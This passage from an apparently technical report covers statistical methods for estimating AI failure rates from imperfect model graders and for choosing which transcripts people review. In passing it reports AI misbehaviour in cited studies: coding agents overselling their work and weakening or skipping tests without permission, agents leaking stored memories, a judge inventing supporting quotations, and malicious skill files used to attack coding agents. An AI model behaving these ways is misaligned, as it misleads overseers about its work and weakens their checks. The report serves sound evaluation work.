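The small sample still leaves a wide range of possible error rates. Catching 34 of 37 failures is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 78% to 98%. Passing all 37 conversations without failures is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 8%. A scanner with that rate would raise nearly 8,000 false alarms on the shop's traffic, and about 5% of all its alarms would be real failures.

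A planted failure may also be easier to find than a real one. A randomly generated statement inserted into a finished conversation can clash with the lines around it, and later turns don't respond to it. Real failures often depend on earlier turns, like the shop assistant's claim about a refund the customer had requested several turns before. Planting can also create errors that people wouldn't count as failures, as happened with most of the ignored values in SAGE. SafetyScan's 92% is therefore good evidence that the scanner notices conspicuous statements of the five kinds its developers chose, but weaker evidence that it notices subtle ones.

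The shop could plant more realistic failures by taking real conversations in which a refund went through and changing only the action log. The assistant's words would stay natural but would no longer be true. If the grader caught 180 out of 200, its sensitivity to this kind of false refund claim would probably be between 85% and 94%. The shop couldn't get an estimate this precise from an audit of passed transcripts of any practical size. But it would still know nothing about kinds of false claims that nobody had thought to plant, which people can find only by reading transcripts that the grader passed.

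## Estimating the true failure rate from imperfect labels

The shop's raw flag rate is 2.44%, but its true failure rate is 0.5%. Grading more transcripts would measure the flag rate more precisely without closing this gap. False alarms raise the flag rate and missed failures lower it. With the shop's grader, the two cancel only if one transcript in six is a failure, and at lower failure rates the flag rate is too high. To estimate the true failure rate, the shop needs some human labels and a way to combine them with the grader's.

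### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If developers know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from the flag rate. Collecting the terms that contain prevalence in the earlier formula for the flag rate gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

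Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator removes the flags that the grader would raise even if nothing were wrong. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad transcripts equally often. For the shop, the correction gives (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%.

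That works because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, developers have to estimate them, and a small error in the estimated specificity can make the estimated failure rate badly wrong.

| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 97.5% | −0.07% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.06% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.56% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.45% |

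A ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes the estimate, but a half-point error in specificity either doubles it or makes it negative. The numerator is the 2.44% of transcripts flagged minus the roughly 2% flagged by mistake. This difference is small, and any error in the 2% carries over almost entirely into the result.

A difference of half a point could also easily arise by chance. The balanced test set has 500 good transcripts, and we expect the grader to wrongly flag about 10 of them. If it flagged 13, the corrected failure rate would be below zero. Developers usually report a negative estimate as zero, which a manager could easily read as "no failures". *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper on estimating failure rates, estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, with limits on how bad the grader can be. This can rule out impossible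 answers, but it can't supply the missing information about specificity.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. They estimate those rates from a calibration set, which is a set of transcripts labelled by both people and the grader. The variance of the corrected rate is a sum of three terms, divided by J²:

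- flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of transcripts graded
- (1 − prevalence)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of good transcripts in the calibration set
- prevalence² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of failures in the calibration set

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance, with minor adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples. In their simulations, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval calculated from the raw grader scores almost never did.

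When failures are rare, the specificity term is by far the largest. With the balanced set of 500 failures and 500 good transcripts, the shop's interval would be 0 to about 1.9%. Replacing 450 of the failures with good transcripts would narrow it to between 0 and about 1.5%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then using the error rates from that set to decide how to divide the remaining labels between failures and good transcripts.

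They give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of incorrect ones and marks 30% of all answers correct. This example is unusually favourable because, after correction for the grader's errors, the estimated share of correct answers is exactly zero, and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the grader had marked 50% of answers correct, the same formula would require nearly 900 labels. An interval ten points wide would also be useless to the shop, whose failure rate is 0.5%.

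To estimate its failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the shop would need about 36,000 good transcripts in its calibration set, which would take about 1,800 hours to read. It could get the same precision without the grader by having people read about 4,800 random transcripts and count the failures.

Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the corrected estimate beats a plain human count with the same number of labels only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They also tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat the human count. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. At the shop's failure rate, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.6% to beat the human count.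 The shop's grader is still very useful for finding failures, but using it with this correction is a poor way to count them.

A release decision needs only a yes or no, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects the limit instead of the estimate. If the shop will accept a failure rate of up to 1%, the matching limit on the flag rate is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88%. The assistant's flag rate of 2.44% is below that. But the limit depends on the same uncertain specificity, so the shop still needs a margin for error before concluding that the assistant passes.

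### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and developers use the sample to measure how far the grader's average is from the human one:

estimated failure rate = flag rate on all transcripts + average of (human label − grader label) in the sample

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so subtracting the grader's label from the reviewer's gives 1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm, and 0 when they agree. Suppose the shop's reviewers label 5,000 random transcripts and find 25 failures, while the grader flags 122 of the same transcripts. The average difference is (25 − 122) / 5,000, or −1.94 percentage points. Adding this to the grader's flag rate of 2.44% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.50%.

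The human labels have to describe the same unit as the rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reformulated the method because people had labelled single documents, while the measure was calculated for each search query. The shop would have a similar problem if its reviewers labelled single replies and it wanted a rate per conversation.

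A refinement called PPI++ lets developers decide how much weight to give the grader:

estimated failure rate = human failure rate in the sample + weight × (flag rate outside the sample − flag rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight for the shop is a little under 0.2, so an extra flag counts as about a fifth of a failure. This is close to the grader's precision of 18.4%, the share of its flags that are real failures.

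*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and proves that in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance, followed by the original method and then Rogan–Gladen. The proof assumes that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of those being measured. The paper's simulations used 2,000 items, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

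The simulations covered failure rates from 10% to 90% and graders with 60% to 80% sensitivity and specificity, which is far from the shop's situation. Applying Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the shop, with 5,000 random transcripts labelled by people, gives these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error around 0.5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.46 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±0.40 points |
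| Human labels alone | ±0.20 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.18 points |

The methods rank in the same order as in the proof, but two of the three that use the grader do worse than using the human labels alone. The original method counts every flag as a full failure and then subtracts the false alarms, but chance variation in the number of false alarms is large enough to obscure the failures. PPI++ avoids this by giving flags less weight, but it improves only slightly on using the human labels alone.

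The same thing seems to have happened on Chen and colleagues' real data from Chatbot Arena. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 10% of the human votes (41 to 49) and two models as judges. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with the original method and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But about 45 votes alone would give an interval roughly 25 points wide by the standard formula, so the judges added nothing. They were often close to guessing, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

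Unlike prediction-powered inference, Rogan–Gladen still works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in real traffic. Suppose the shop used its balanced test set for prediction-powered inference. People labelled 50% of those transcripts as failures and the grader flagged 46%, so the method would add four points to the flag rate in real traffic and report a failure rate of 6.44%. Rogan–Gladen would use the same set to measure sensitivity and specificity, and would report 0.5%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations, and Chen and colleagues left the problem to future work. PPI++ is therefore the better choice if the labelled transcripts are a random sample, and Rogan–Gladen is better if someone collected extra failures without recording how.

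### Reading more of the flagged transcripts

If the developers do record how they chose the transcripts, they can do much better than either. A random sample of 5,000 wastes most of the reviewers' time, because nine-tenths of the failures are in flagged transcripts and the sample contains only about 122 of those. In stratified sampling, the developers divide the transcripts into groups, sample some groups more heavily than others, and weight each sampled transcript by one divided by its chance of selection.

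Suppose the shop's reviewers read 1,000 of the 2,440 flagged transcripts and 4,000 of the 97,560 that passed. Each flagged transcript they read stands for 2.44 transcripts, and each passed one stands for about 24.4. They would expect to find about 184 failures among the flagged transcripts and two among the passed ones. The estimated total is therefore 184 × 2.44 + 2 × 24.4, or about 498 failures. The margin of error on the failure rate is roughly ±0.09 percentage points, half the margin from PPI++ with the same amount of reading.

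The estimate is least reliable for the passed transcripts, where each failure reviewers find adds about 24 to the total. If they found five instead of two, the estimate would rise from 498 to 571. They therefore need to read many passed transcripts to learn much about missed failures, as in the audits described earlier.

Developers can divide transcripts in other ways too. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews for qualities on which the grader predicts human ratings well. This saves the most reviewing when the grader is good at some qualities and poor at others, and the ones it is good at make up most of the work. If the shop also checked for rudeness, which is harder to judge, its reviewers could spend more time on that and less on refunds.

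Developers can also give each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into a few groups. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Each day, the system estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from another model. Across three policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

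A bad risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights correct for each item's chance of being sampled. When the researchers made the score much worse in a simulation, the interval became 63% wider but the average estimate barely moved. Relying too heavily on the score is a bigger danger. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the interval by about 46% compared with ignoring it. When they sampled in proportion to the score's fourth power, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with simple proportional sampling. Low-scoring items were so unlikely to be chosen that the few in the sample carried very large weights.

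*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches by dividing items into groups and sampling the riskier items in each group more often. The groups limit the damage when the scores are unreliable.

Weights correct for how items were chosen, but not for wrong labels. At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items, so its false alarms remain in the estimate. When a category is rare, false alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do, as in the shop's case. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the labeller catches 90% of those but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are then false, and the measured rate is 90% too high.

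Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about 10% of the measured rate. The shop's false positive rate is well above that threshold, at 82% of its measured rate. Pinterest also selects items for human checking with the same weighted method it uses for the main sample. If the labeller makes more mistakes on widely seen items, test cases chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates for the correction.

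### Comparing two systems

Developers often care less about the exact failure rate than about whether a new version is better than the old one. Comparing raw flag rates can give the wrong answer, because the grader's mistakes may differ between the two versions and so not cancel out.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) studied whether AI agents become less safe as they store memories of earlier tasks. For example, an agent working in an office might retrieve one patient's records while answering another patient. Agents answered the same messages with and without memory, and a grader based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 marked each response safe or unsafe. A human annotator then checked 855 pairs of responses.

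| | Unsafe according to the human | Unsafe according to the grader | Grader's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 83 (9.7%) | 114 (13.3%) | 4.5% |
| With memory | 177 (20.7%) | 287 (33.6%) | 16.5% |
| Difference | 11.0 points | 20.2 points | |

Memory made the agents less safe, but the grader's errors nearly doubled the apparent effect. The grader caught at least 95% of the unsafe responses in both conditions, so nearly all of the distortion came from false alarms. Some of these were clearly connected to memory. In one, a student asked about his graduation and the agent retrieved his own record, which the grader labeled a confidentiality violation. In another, the grader flagged a reply as revealing details about a patient called Thomas Davis, who appeared in the retrieved memory but not in the reply.

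Correcting both conditions with the same error rates would make the estimate worse. If the researchers had measured the grader only on responses without memory and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to both conditions, the apparent rise would have grown from 20.2 points to 22.3. The correction would have subtracted the same 4.5% false-alarm rate from each condition, then divided the difference between them by a J of 0.91.

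Al-Tawaha and colleagues acknowledge that their violation rates are upper bounds, but their main finding is that violations increase as memory accumulates. They argue that the grader can't have created this trend because none of its typical mistakes depends on how much memory the agent has. That is plausible but not established, because the false positive rate more than tripled when the agents had any memory, and the audit breaks errors down by dataset, type of violation and cause, but not by amount of memory. A separate experiment without a grader provides better evidence. The researchers planted unique passwords in coding agents' files, then searched the agents' output for exact copies. Leaks became more common with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, although each was tested on only 20 tasks.

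Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when researchers share one calibration set between two models. The specificity terms in the Rogan–Gladen formula cancel, and what remains is simple:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

If the grader's error rates differ between the models, the raw difference is wrong, and dividing by a J below 1 makes the error larger. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judge models read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer.

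In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, so its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's calibration set put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which would have made a researcher very confident that Qwen was more accurate.

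Calibrating each model on its own set removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, also calibrated separately, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better, PPI++ correctly found almost no difference between the models, while shared calibration still put Gemma clearly behind.

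Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before relying on any correction. A large difference is a good reason not to use the same calibration set for both models. A small difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe, especially when failures are rare. Suppose the shop tests a second assistant that also fails in 0.5% of conversations, but its replies are wordier, so the grader flags 3% of its good transcripts instead of 2%. J is 0.88 for the old assistant and 0.87 for the new one, but correcting the new one's results with the old one's calibration set would give a failure rate of 1.63%, more than three times the true rate. The shop should compare the two false positive rates directly, which requires people to label transcripts from both assistants.

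### What the calibration set has to match

All these methods depend on human labels that represent the transcripts being measured. Rogan–Gladen allows failures to be more or less common in the calibration set than in those transcripts, but it assumes the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both. Prediction-powered inference and stratified sampling avoid that assumption by having people label a new random sample of the transcripts, with known chances of selection. Developers who reuse old labels to save money must assume that neither the grader nor the conversations have changed in ways that affect the estimate.

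A change in what customers ask about can break the assumption. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 6% of good conversations about refunds and 1% of all others. When a fifth of conversations are about refunds, its overall false positive rate is 2%. If that share rises to two-fifths after Christmas, the false positive rate rises to 3%, and the corrected failure rate would more than triple even if the assistant failed no more often. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining the results. The shop could do this by topic, but each topic would need enough labels of its own.

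Developers also shouldn't calibrate on transcripts they used to tune the grader. If tuning had reduced the false positive rate to 1% on those transcripts but left it at 2% on new ones, calibrating on them would raise the shop's corrected failure rate from 0.5% to 1.6%.

Finally, the methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the shop's reviewers mistakenly mark one good transcript in 200 as a failure. Even if they read all 100,000 transcripts, they would report a failure rate of about 1%, twice the true figure, and a grader calibrated on their labels would reproduce the error. Because this failure is so rare, reading every transcript marked as a failure a second time would take little time and remove most of these errors.

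## Choosing which transcripts people read

Weights can correct for how the shop drew its sample, but the shop still has to decide which transcripts its reviewers should read. Three minutes may be enough to confirm a simple flag, but reading a long conversation alongside its action log takes longer, so this report assumes ten minutes per transcript from here on. At that rate, reading all 100,000 transcripts would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person. Reading only the 2,440 flagged transcripts would take about 407 hours. A shop with 400 hours could therefore read almost all the flagged transcripts but no others. Whether it should do so depends on the purpose of the review.

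### Correcting labels and estimating rates

Reviewers who want to correct individual labels should start with those most likely to be wrong or whose errors would do the most harm. About 82% of the shop's flags are wrong, so reviewers who read six flagged transcripts in an hour correct about five labels. If they read randomly chosen passes instead, they would need about 325 hours to find one missed failure.

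Estimating a rate requires a different sample, in which every transcript has a known chance of selection. Suppose reviewers read the 200 transcripts that the grader was least sure about and find 40 failures. The 20% failure rate applies only to those 200 transcripts. The grader's accuracy on them may also differ from its accuracy elsewhere, because the shop picked them for being hard. One set of readings can serve both purposes, but only if the shop records how it chose each transcript and includes some that nothing had marked as suspicious.

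### Signals that a verdict may be wrong

The grader's own confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it is a poor one. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) asked GPT-4-turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer and how confident it was. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. Given a correct verdict and a wrong one, it was more confident in the correct one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's internal probabilities for each answer did a little better, at 64%. Confidence can reveal cases that are difficult for the grader, but not a rule it has misunderstood, because it will be just as sure of verdicts based on that misunderstanding as of its correct ones.

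Split votes among repeated runs are a better sign that the judge is wrong, but they are rare. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to judge whether a predicted request matched the user's actual next request, with three votes on each case. A person then checked 100 cases and found that the judge was right on 91 of the 96 unanimous verdicts and two of the four split ones. Reading only the split cases would have found an error in half of them, but missed the five errors among the unanimous verdicts.

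Different models make somewhat different mistakes, so looking for disagreement between them catches more errors. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) uses three models from different families to judge whether a malicious instruction file succeeded in making a coding agent misbehave. It treats the majority label as trustworthy when the judges agree, and treats disagreement as a sign that the agent's behaviour was ambiguous. Its reading of disagreement seems right, but it trusts agreement too much. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9% of the items where they all agreed, and the three models in Cohn and colleagues' tutoring study shared a tendency to diagnose conceptual gaps.

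In the same project, a judge made up supporting quotations for most of the successful attacks it reported. The researchers now check quotations against the transcript, much as in the customer-service deception test described earlier, but a judge can still misread a real line. One judge quoted "I did not execute the preflight" as evidence that the attack had worked.

Severity is a different kind of signal, because it measures how much a mistake would matter and is a poor guide to how likely one is. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. The study looked for "overselling", where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens a check on its work without permission.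 The grader found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Someone reading only the severe cases would read about 86 sessions instead of about 1,660.

Severity is one of the harder things for a grader to judge. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had GPT-5.4 label the problems that developers complained about in 20,574 coding sessions. On a sample of 100, the model matched the experts' final label for severity 64% of the time, compared with 96% for whether the problem had been resolved. The experts agreed on severity only 71% of the time before discussing it. If reviewers read only severe flags, they won't see serious failures that the grader rated as mild or missed completely.

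A grader can also have a way to flag uncertain verdicts. Transluce's grader marks a verdict as a "tough call" when the evidence for each side is about equally strong, or when its judgment changes as it works through the rubric. This catches borderline cases and, if the rubric allows for it, transcripts with missing evidence. A shop grader that receives half an action log should be able to answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. But a grader can only report missing evidence that it detects, and the models in the tutoring study used their "not enough evidence" label less than half as often as people did.

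Transluce tells its grader to treat severity as absent when the transcript leaves it unknown. This default is sensible for a published rate of severe cases because it reduces false alarms. But it would be a bad rule for choosing which transcripts people read, because sessions missing crucial evidence would be grouped with the mild ones.

Sometimes the grader's verdict is the most useful signal for choosing which transcripts people read. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to test whether AI agents follow company policies, compared its language-model judge with people on 207 cases. The judge flagged violations in 159 cases and people found them in 42. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong, compared with one in twelve of its passes. A team that knows its grader errs this heavily toward false alarms should check flags before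 acting on them, however confident the grader is. The team can learn this only by having people label some flagged cases and some passed ones.

All these signals come from graders, so they cannot flag an error that every model makes confidently on every run. Reviewers can find such errors only in transcripts chosen for some other reason, and the simplest way to include such transcripts is to draw a random sample.

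### Selective evaluation

Most teams choose the confidence threshold for escalation by hand. In selective evaluation, developers instead use human labels to calculate a threshold at which the grader's accepted verdicts meet a stated level of agreement with people. The grader gives a verdict only when its confidence is above that threshold. Jung and colleagues developed a version for choosing between two chatbot answers.

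1. Estimate confidence. The developers show the judge a few examples labelled by one person and ask for its verdict, then repeat this with examples from other people, typically five in all. They average the probabilities the judge gives to each answer, and the average for the winning answer is its confidence. If the simulated people disagree, confidence is low.
2. Choose a threshold. The developers run the judge on about 500 human-labelled cases. Starting with a very strict threshold, they count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the limit exceeds the error rate they are willing to accept.
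3. Escalate the rest. A case below the threshold goes to a stronger and more expensive judge, which has its own threshold. If the strongest judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

Because step 2 uses an upper limit on the error rate, a threshold can fail even when its measured error rate is acceptable. Suppose the developers will accept a 20% error rate, and 300 of the 500 cases are above some threshold. If the judge is wrong on 54 of the 300, its measured error rate is 18%, but the upper limit is about 21%, so the threshold fails. With 48 errors, the upper limit is about 19%, and the threshold passes.

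The guarantee has two parts. For an accepted error rate α and a chance δ of bad luck, the chosen threshold satisfies

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. The first probability is an average over new cases whose verdicts the system accepts. The second concerns the luck of the calibration set. With δ at 0.1, as in the experiments, up to one calibration set in ten may produce a threshold that breaks the promise.

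Jung and colleagues tested this on a subset of Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. Their system gave verdicts on 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on over 80% of those, with 88.1% of the verdicts coming from the cheaper Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. When the target was 85% agreement, the system met it in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave verdicts on 63.2% of cases. Accepting every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence covered 95.2% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of splits. These models are now obsolete, but the comparison of methods is still useful.

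On one benchmark, simulating people cut the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 21.7 percentage points to 9.5. The gap still fell to 11.3 when the examples had random labels, so most of the gain probably came from asking the judge several times with different examples, and only a little from imitating people's preferences.

Human annotators agreed with each other less often on the cases that the system escalated. An average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on cases the system judged, compared with 81.5% on cases where it gave no verdict. The escalated cases were ones that people also find difficult, so a single reviewer's label is less reliable on them.

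Later work has extended the method. *SCOPE* (2026) also judges pairs of answers, and measures uncertainty by having the model judge each pair in both orders, so that a bias toward the first answer isn't mistaken for confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a judge to decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct, rather than which of two answers is better. If the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again. If its confidence is still low, it abstains and marks the case for human review. The study excluded these cases from automated evaluation but did not have people review them.

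Searching for evidence is a good idea for failure detection too, because it can reduce the grader's ignorance instead of just measuring it. The shop's grader could fetch the payment record before giving up on a refund claim. But Badshah and colleagues also show how easily a guarantee can weaken. They prove theirs for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, then search many pairs on the calibration data for the one that accepts the most verdicts. With enough attempts, some pair may pass by luck, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried. Jung and colleagues avoid most of this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

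### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers average agreement over accepted verdicts, so it has the same weakness as other agreement figures when failures are rare. If the shop accepted every pass from its grader and sent every flag to people, it could guarantee 99% agreement on the accepted verdicts while missing more than half of its failures.

Badshah and colleagues use "false discovery rate" to mean the error rate among all accepted verdicts, both passes and flags. The term can also mislead, because many readers will take it to mean the share of flags that are wrong. If the shop accepted all its grader's verdicts, the rate would be 2%, even though 82% of the flags would be false.

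Developers can get a more useful guarantee by using known failures to set the threshold, so that the grader flags or escalates at least a stated share of them. To show with 95% confidence that the grader misses no more than 10% of failures, they need at least 29 known failures, and the grader must flag or escalate all of them. A random calibration set of 500 transcripts from the shop would contain only two or three failures, so the shop would have to collect or plant the rest, and the guarantee would apply only to failures like the ones it used.

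The method also assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. Jung and colleagues mildly violated this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and the system still met its target in more than 90% of splits. This is encouraging for a shop that replaces its assistant's model, but both sets of answers came from the same site and similar users. A new product line or kind of customer complaint would be a bigger change.

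Even when a guarantee holds, it covers only how well the LLM's judgments match people's. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers such guarantees, warns readers not to treat them as certificates of correctness.

### A second model as sceptic

A second model can also save reviewers' time by challenging each flag before a person sees it. In Transluce's study, Claude Opus 5 graded the sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked any case flagged as severe. It wrote the strongest argument it could that the agent had done nothing wrong, weighed that argument against the original judgement, and decided whether to overturn the judgement. The researchers read the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubric.

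Transluce had also run earlier versions of the rubric on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the severe flags and compared the grader with a small set of hand-labelled sessions. These checks were meant to improve the rubric. Transluce does not report how many flags the checker rejected or how often people agreed with the final verdicts. The precision of the flags for severe overselling (1.8% of SWE-chat sessions) and severe monitor evasion (1.9%) is therefore unknown, though it is probably much better than an unchecked grader's.

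Tang and colleagues report the figures that Transluce leaves out, for a similar pipeline that uses some of the same public sessions. GPT-5.4 first extracted 29,896 episodes in which a developer seemed to be pushing back against the agent, each with supporting quotations. In a second pass, the same model judged whether the quotations supported the claim. It rejected 46.1% of the episodes, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be real (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%).

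The rejections are surprisingly useful given that the model was checking its own work. Checking one claim against a few quotations is easier than searching a whole session for problems, which may explain why the second pass caught mistakes from the first. The researchers read 100 of the original episodes and found two recurring kinds of error. The model had flagged agents for violating its own standards when the developer hadn't complained, and for things that depended on files or outputs missing from the log. Requiring evidence for each claim is well suited to removing both kinds of error.

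It is harder to tell which episodes the checker removed by mistake, because the 200 that the experts read included none of the 13,778 it removed. The experts also rated how completely the pipeline covered 30 sessions, on a scale from 0 (missed valid episodes) to 2 (captured all of them), and the average was 1.77. That suggests few losses, but it doesn't mean the sensitivity was 88%, because a rating of 1 could stand for one missed episode or several. The rating also covers only problems that a developer noticed and complained about. If an agent falsely reported success and the developer believed it, this study would not count that as a failure.

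Some real failures are easy for a sceptic to dismiss. Transluce found omissions hard to detect, such as an agent declaring code ready to merge without running the required review, because the grader has to check the whole session to show that something never happened. In many cases of monitor evasion, the agent had skipped tests and claimed they were unrelated to its change, usually without checking. A model asked to write the best defence of the agent will find that excuse in the transcript. Transluce's rubric tells the grader not to accept an agent's word that a check was irrelevant, and a checker needs the same instruction.

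Suppose the shop's checker rejects 90% of false alarms and 10% of real failures. Reviewers would then receive 604 flags instead of 2,440, and 67% of them would be real. Reading them would take about 101 hours instead of 407, but the shop would lose 45 of the 450 failures its grader had caught. About one in 41 of the 1,836 rejected flags would be a real failure, compared with about one in 1,950 of the transcripts the grader passed. Reading 200 random rejections would take 33 hours and turn up about five real failures. Any pipeline with a checker should include this step, because it takes little reviewer time and shows what the checker is discarding.

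When recorded facts can settle whether a flag is correct, a simple program is a better checker than a second model. In *PROBE*, one version of the model trained to provoke violations got better at triggering false alarms from the judge. The number of cases the judge flagged because an agent changed data without getting confirmation rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a fixed rule that looked for the same violation confirmed none of them. The shop could automatically reject a flag when the payment log shows that the refund had already gone through. That rule can't determine whether "should be on its way" is a false claim, so people would still read the remaining flags.

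### Spending 400 hours

With 400 hours, the shop has time for 2,400 ten-minute readings. Suppose it has no second-model checker, but its grader marks 300 flags as severe because a customer may have lost money. Another 1,200 verdicts, 600 flags and 600 passes, are uncertain because repeated runs disagreed or the grader returned "cannot tell". The table gives each group an invented number of real failures, adding up to the usual 500.

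| Group | Transcripts | Real failures | Transcripts read | Hours | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flags | 300 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| Uncertain verdicts | 1,200 | 75 | 300 | 110 | about 19 |
| Other flags | 1,540 | 240 | 540 | 90 | about 84 |
| Other passes | 96,960 | 35 | 900 | 150 | probably none |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 2,040 | 400 | about 253 |

Reviewers read every transcript flagged as severe, because each may involve a customer who is owed money, and a random sample from each of the other groups. Two people read each uncertain transcript because people are most likely to disagree on these, and ten of the 110 hours are for settling about 60 disagreements. The other flagged transcripts are not marked as urgent, but reviewers need to read some of them because they contain almost half of all the failures, and an estimate that left them out would be far too low.

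Spending all 400 hours on flagged transcripts would confirm about 443 failures, so this plan confirms about 190 fewer. In return, the shop can estimate its failure rate to within roughly 0.13 percentage points and has some protection against failures the grader misses. Reading 2,400 transcripts at random would estimate the rate to within about 0.28 points and find only 12 failures.

The 150 hours spent on confident passes are the hardest to justify, because reviewers have a 72% chance of finding no failures, and even if they find none, as many as 320 missed failures could remain. But if the assistant had started making a new kind of false claim in one of every 200 passes and the grader never flagged it, a team that read only flagged transcripts would never see it. Reviewers who also read the confident passes would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one example.

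The uncertain cases also look like a poor use of reviewers' time, at 19 failures in 110 hours. They are mainly useful for showing where the rubric is unclear, and a hundred of them might be enough for that. If reviewers keep finding the same ambiguity, the shop should fix the rubric and move the remaining hours to other flags.

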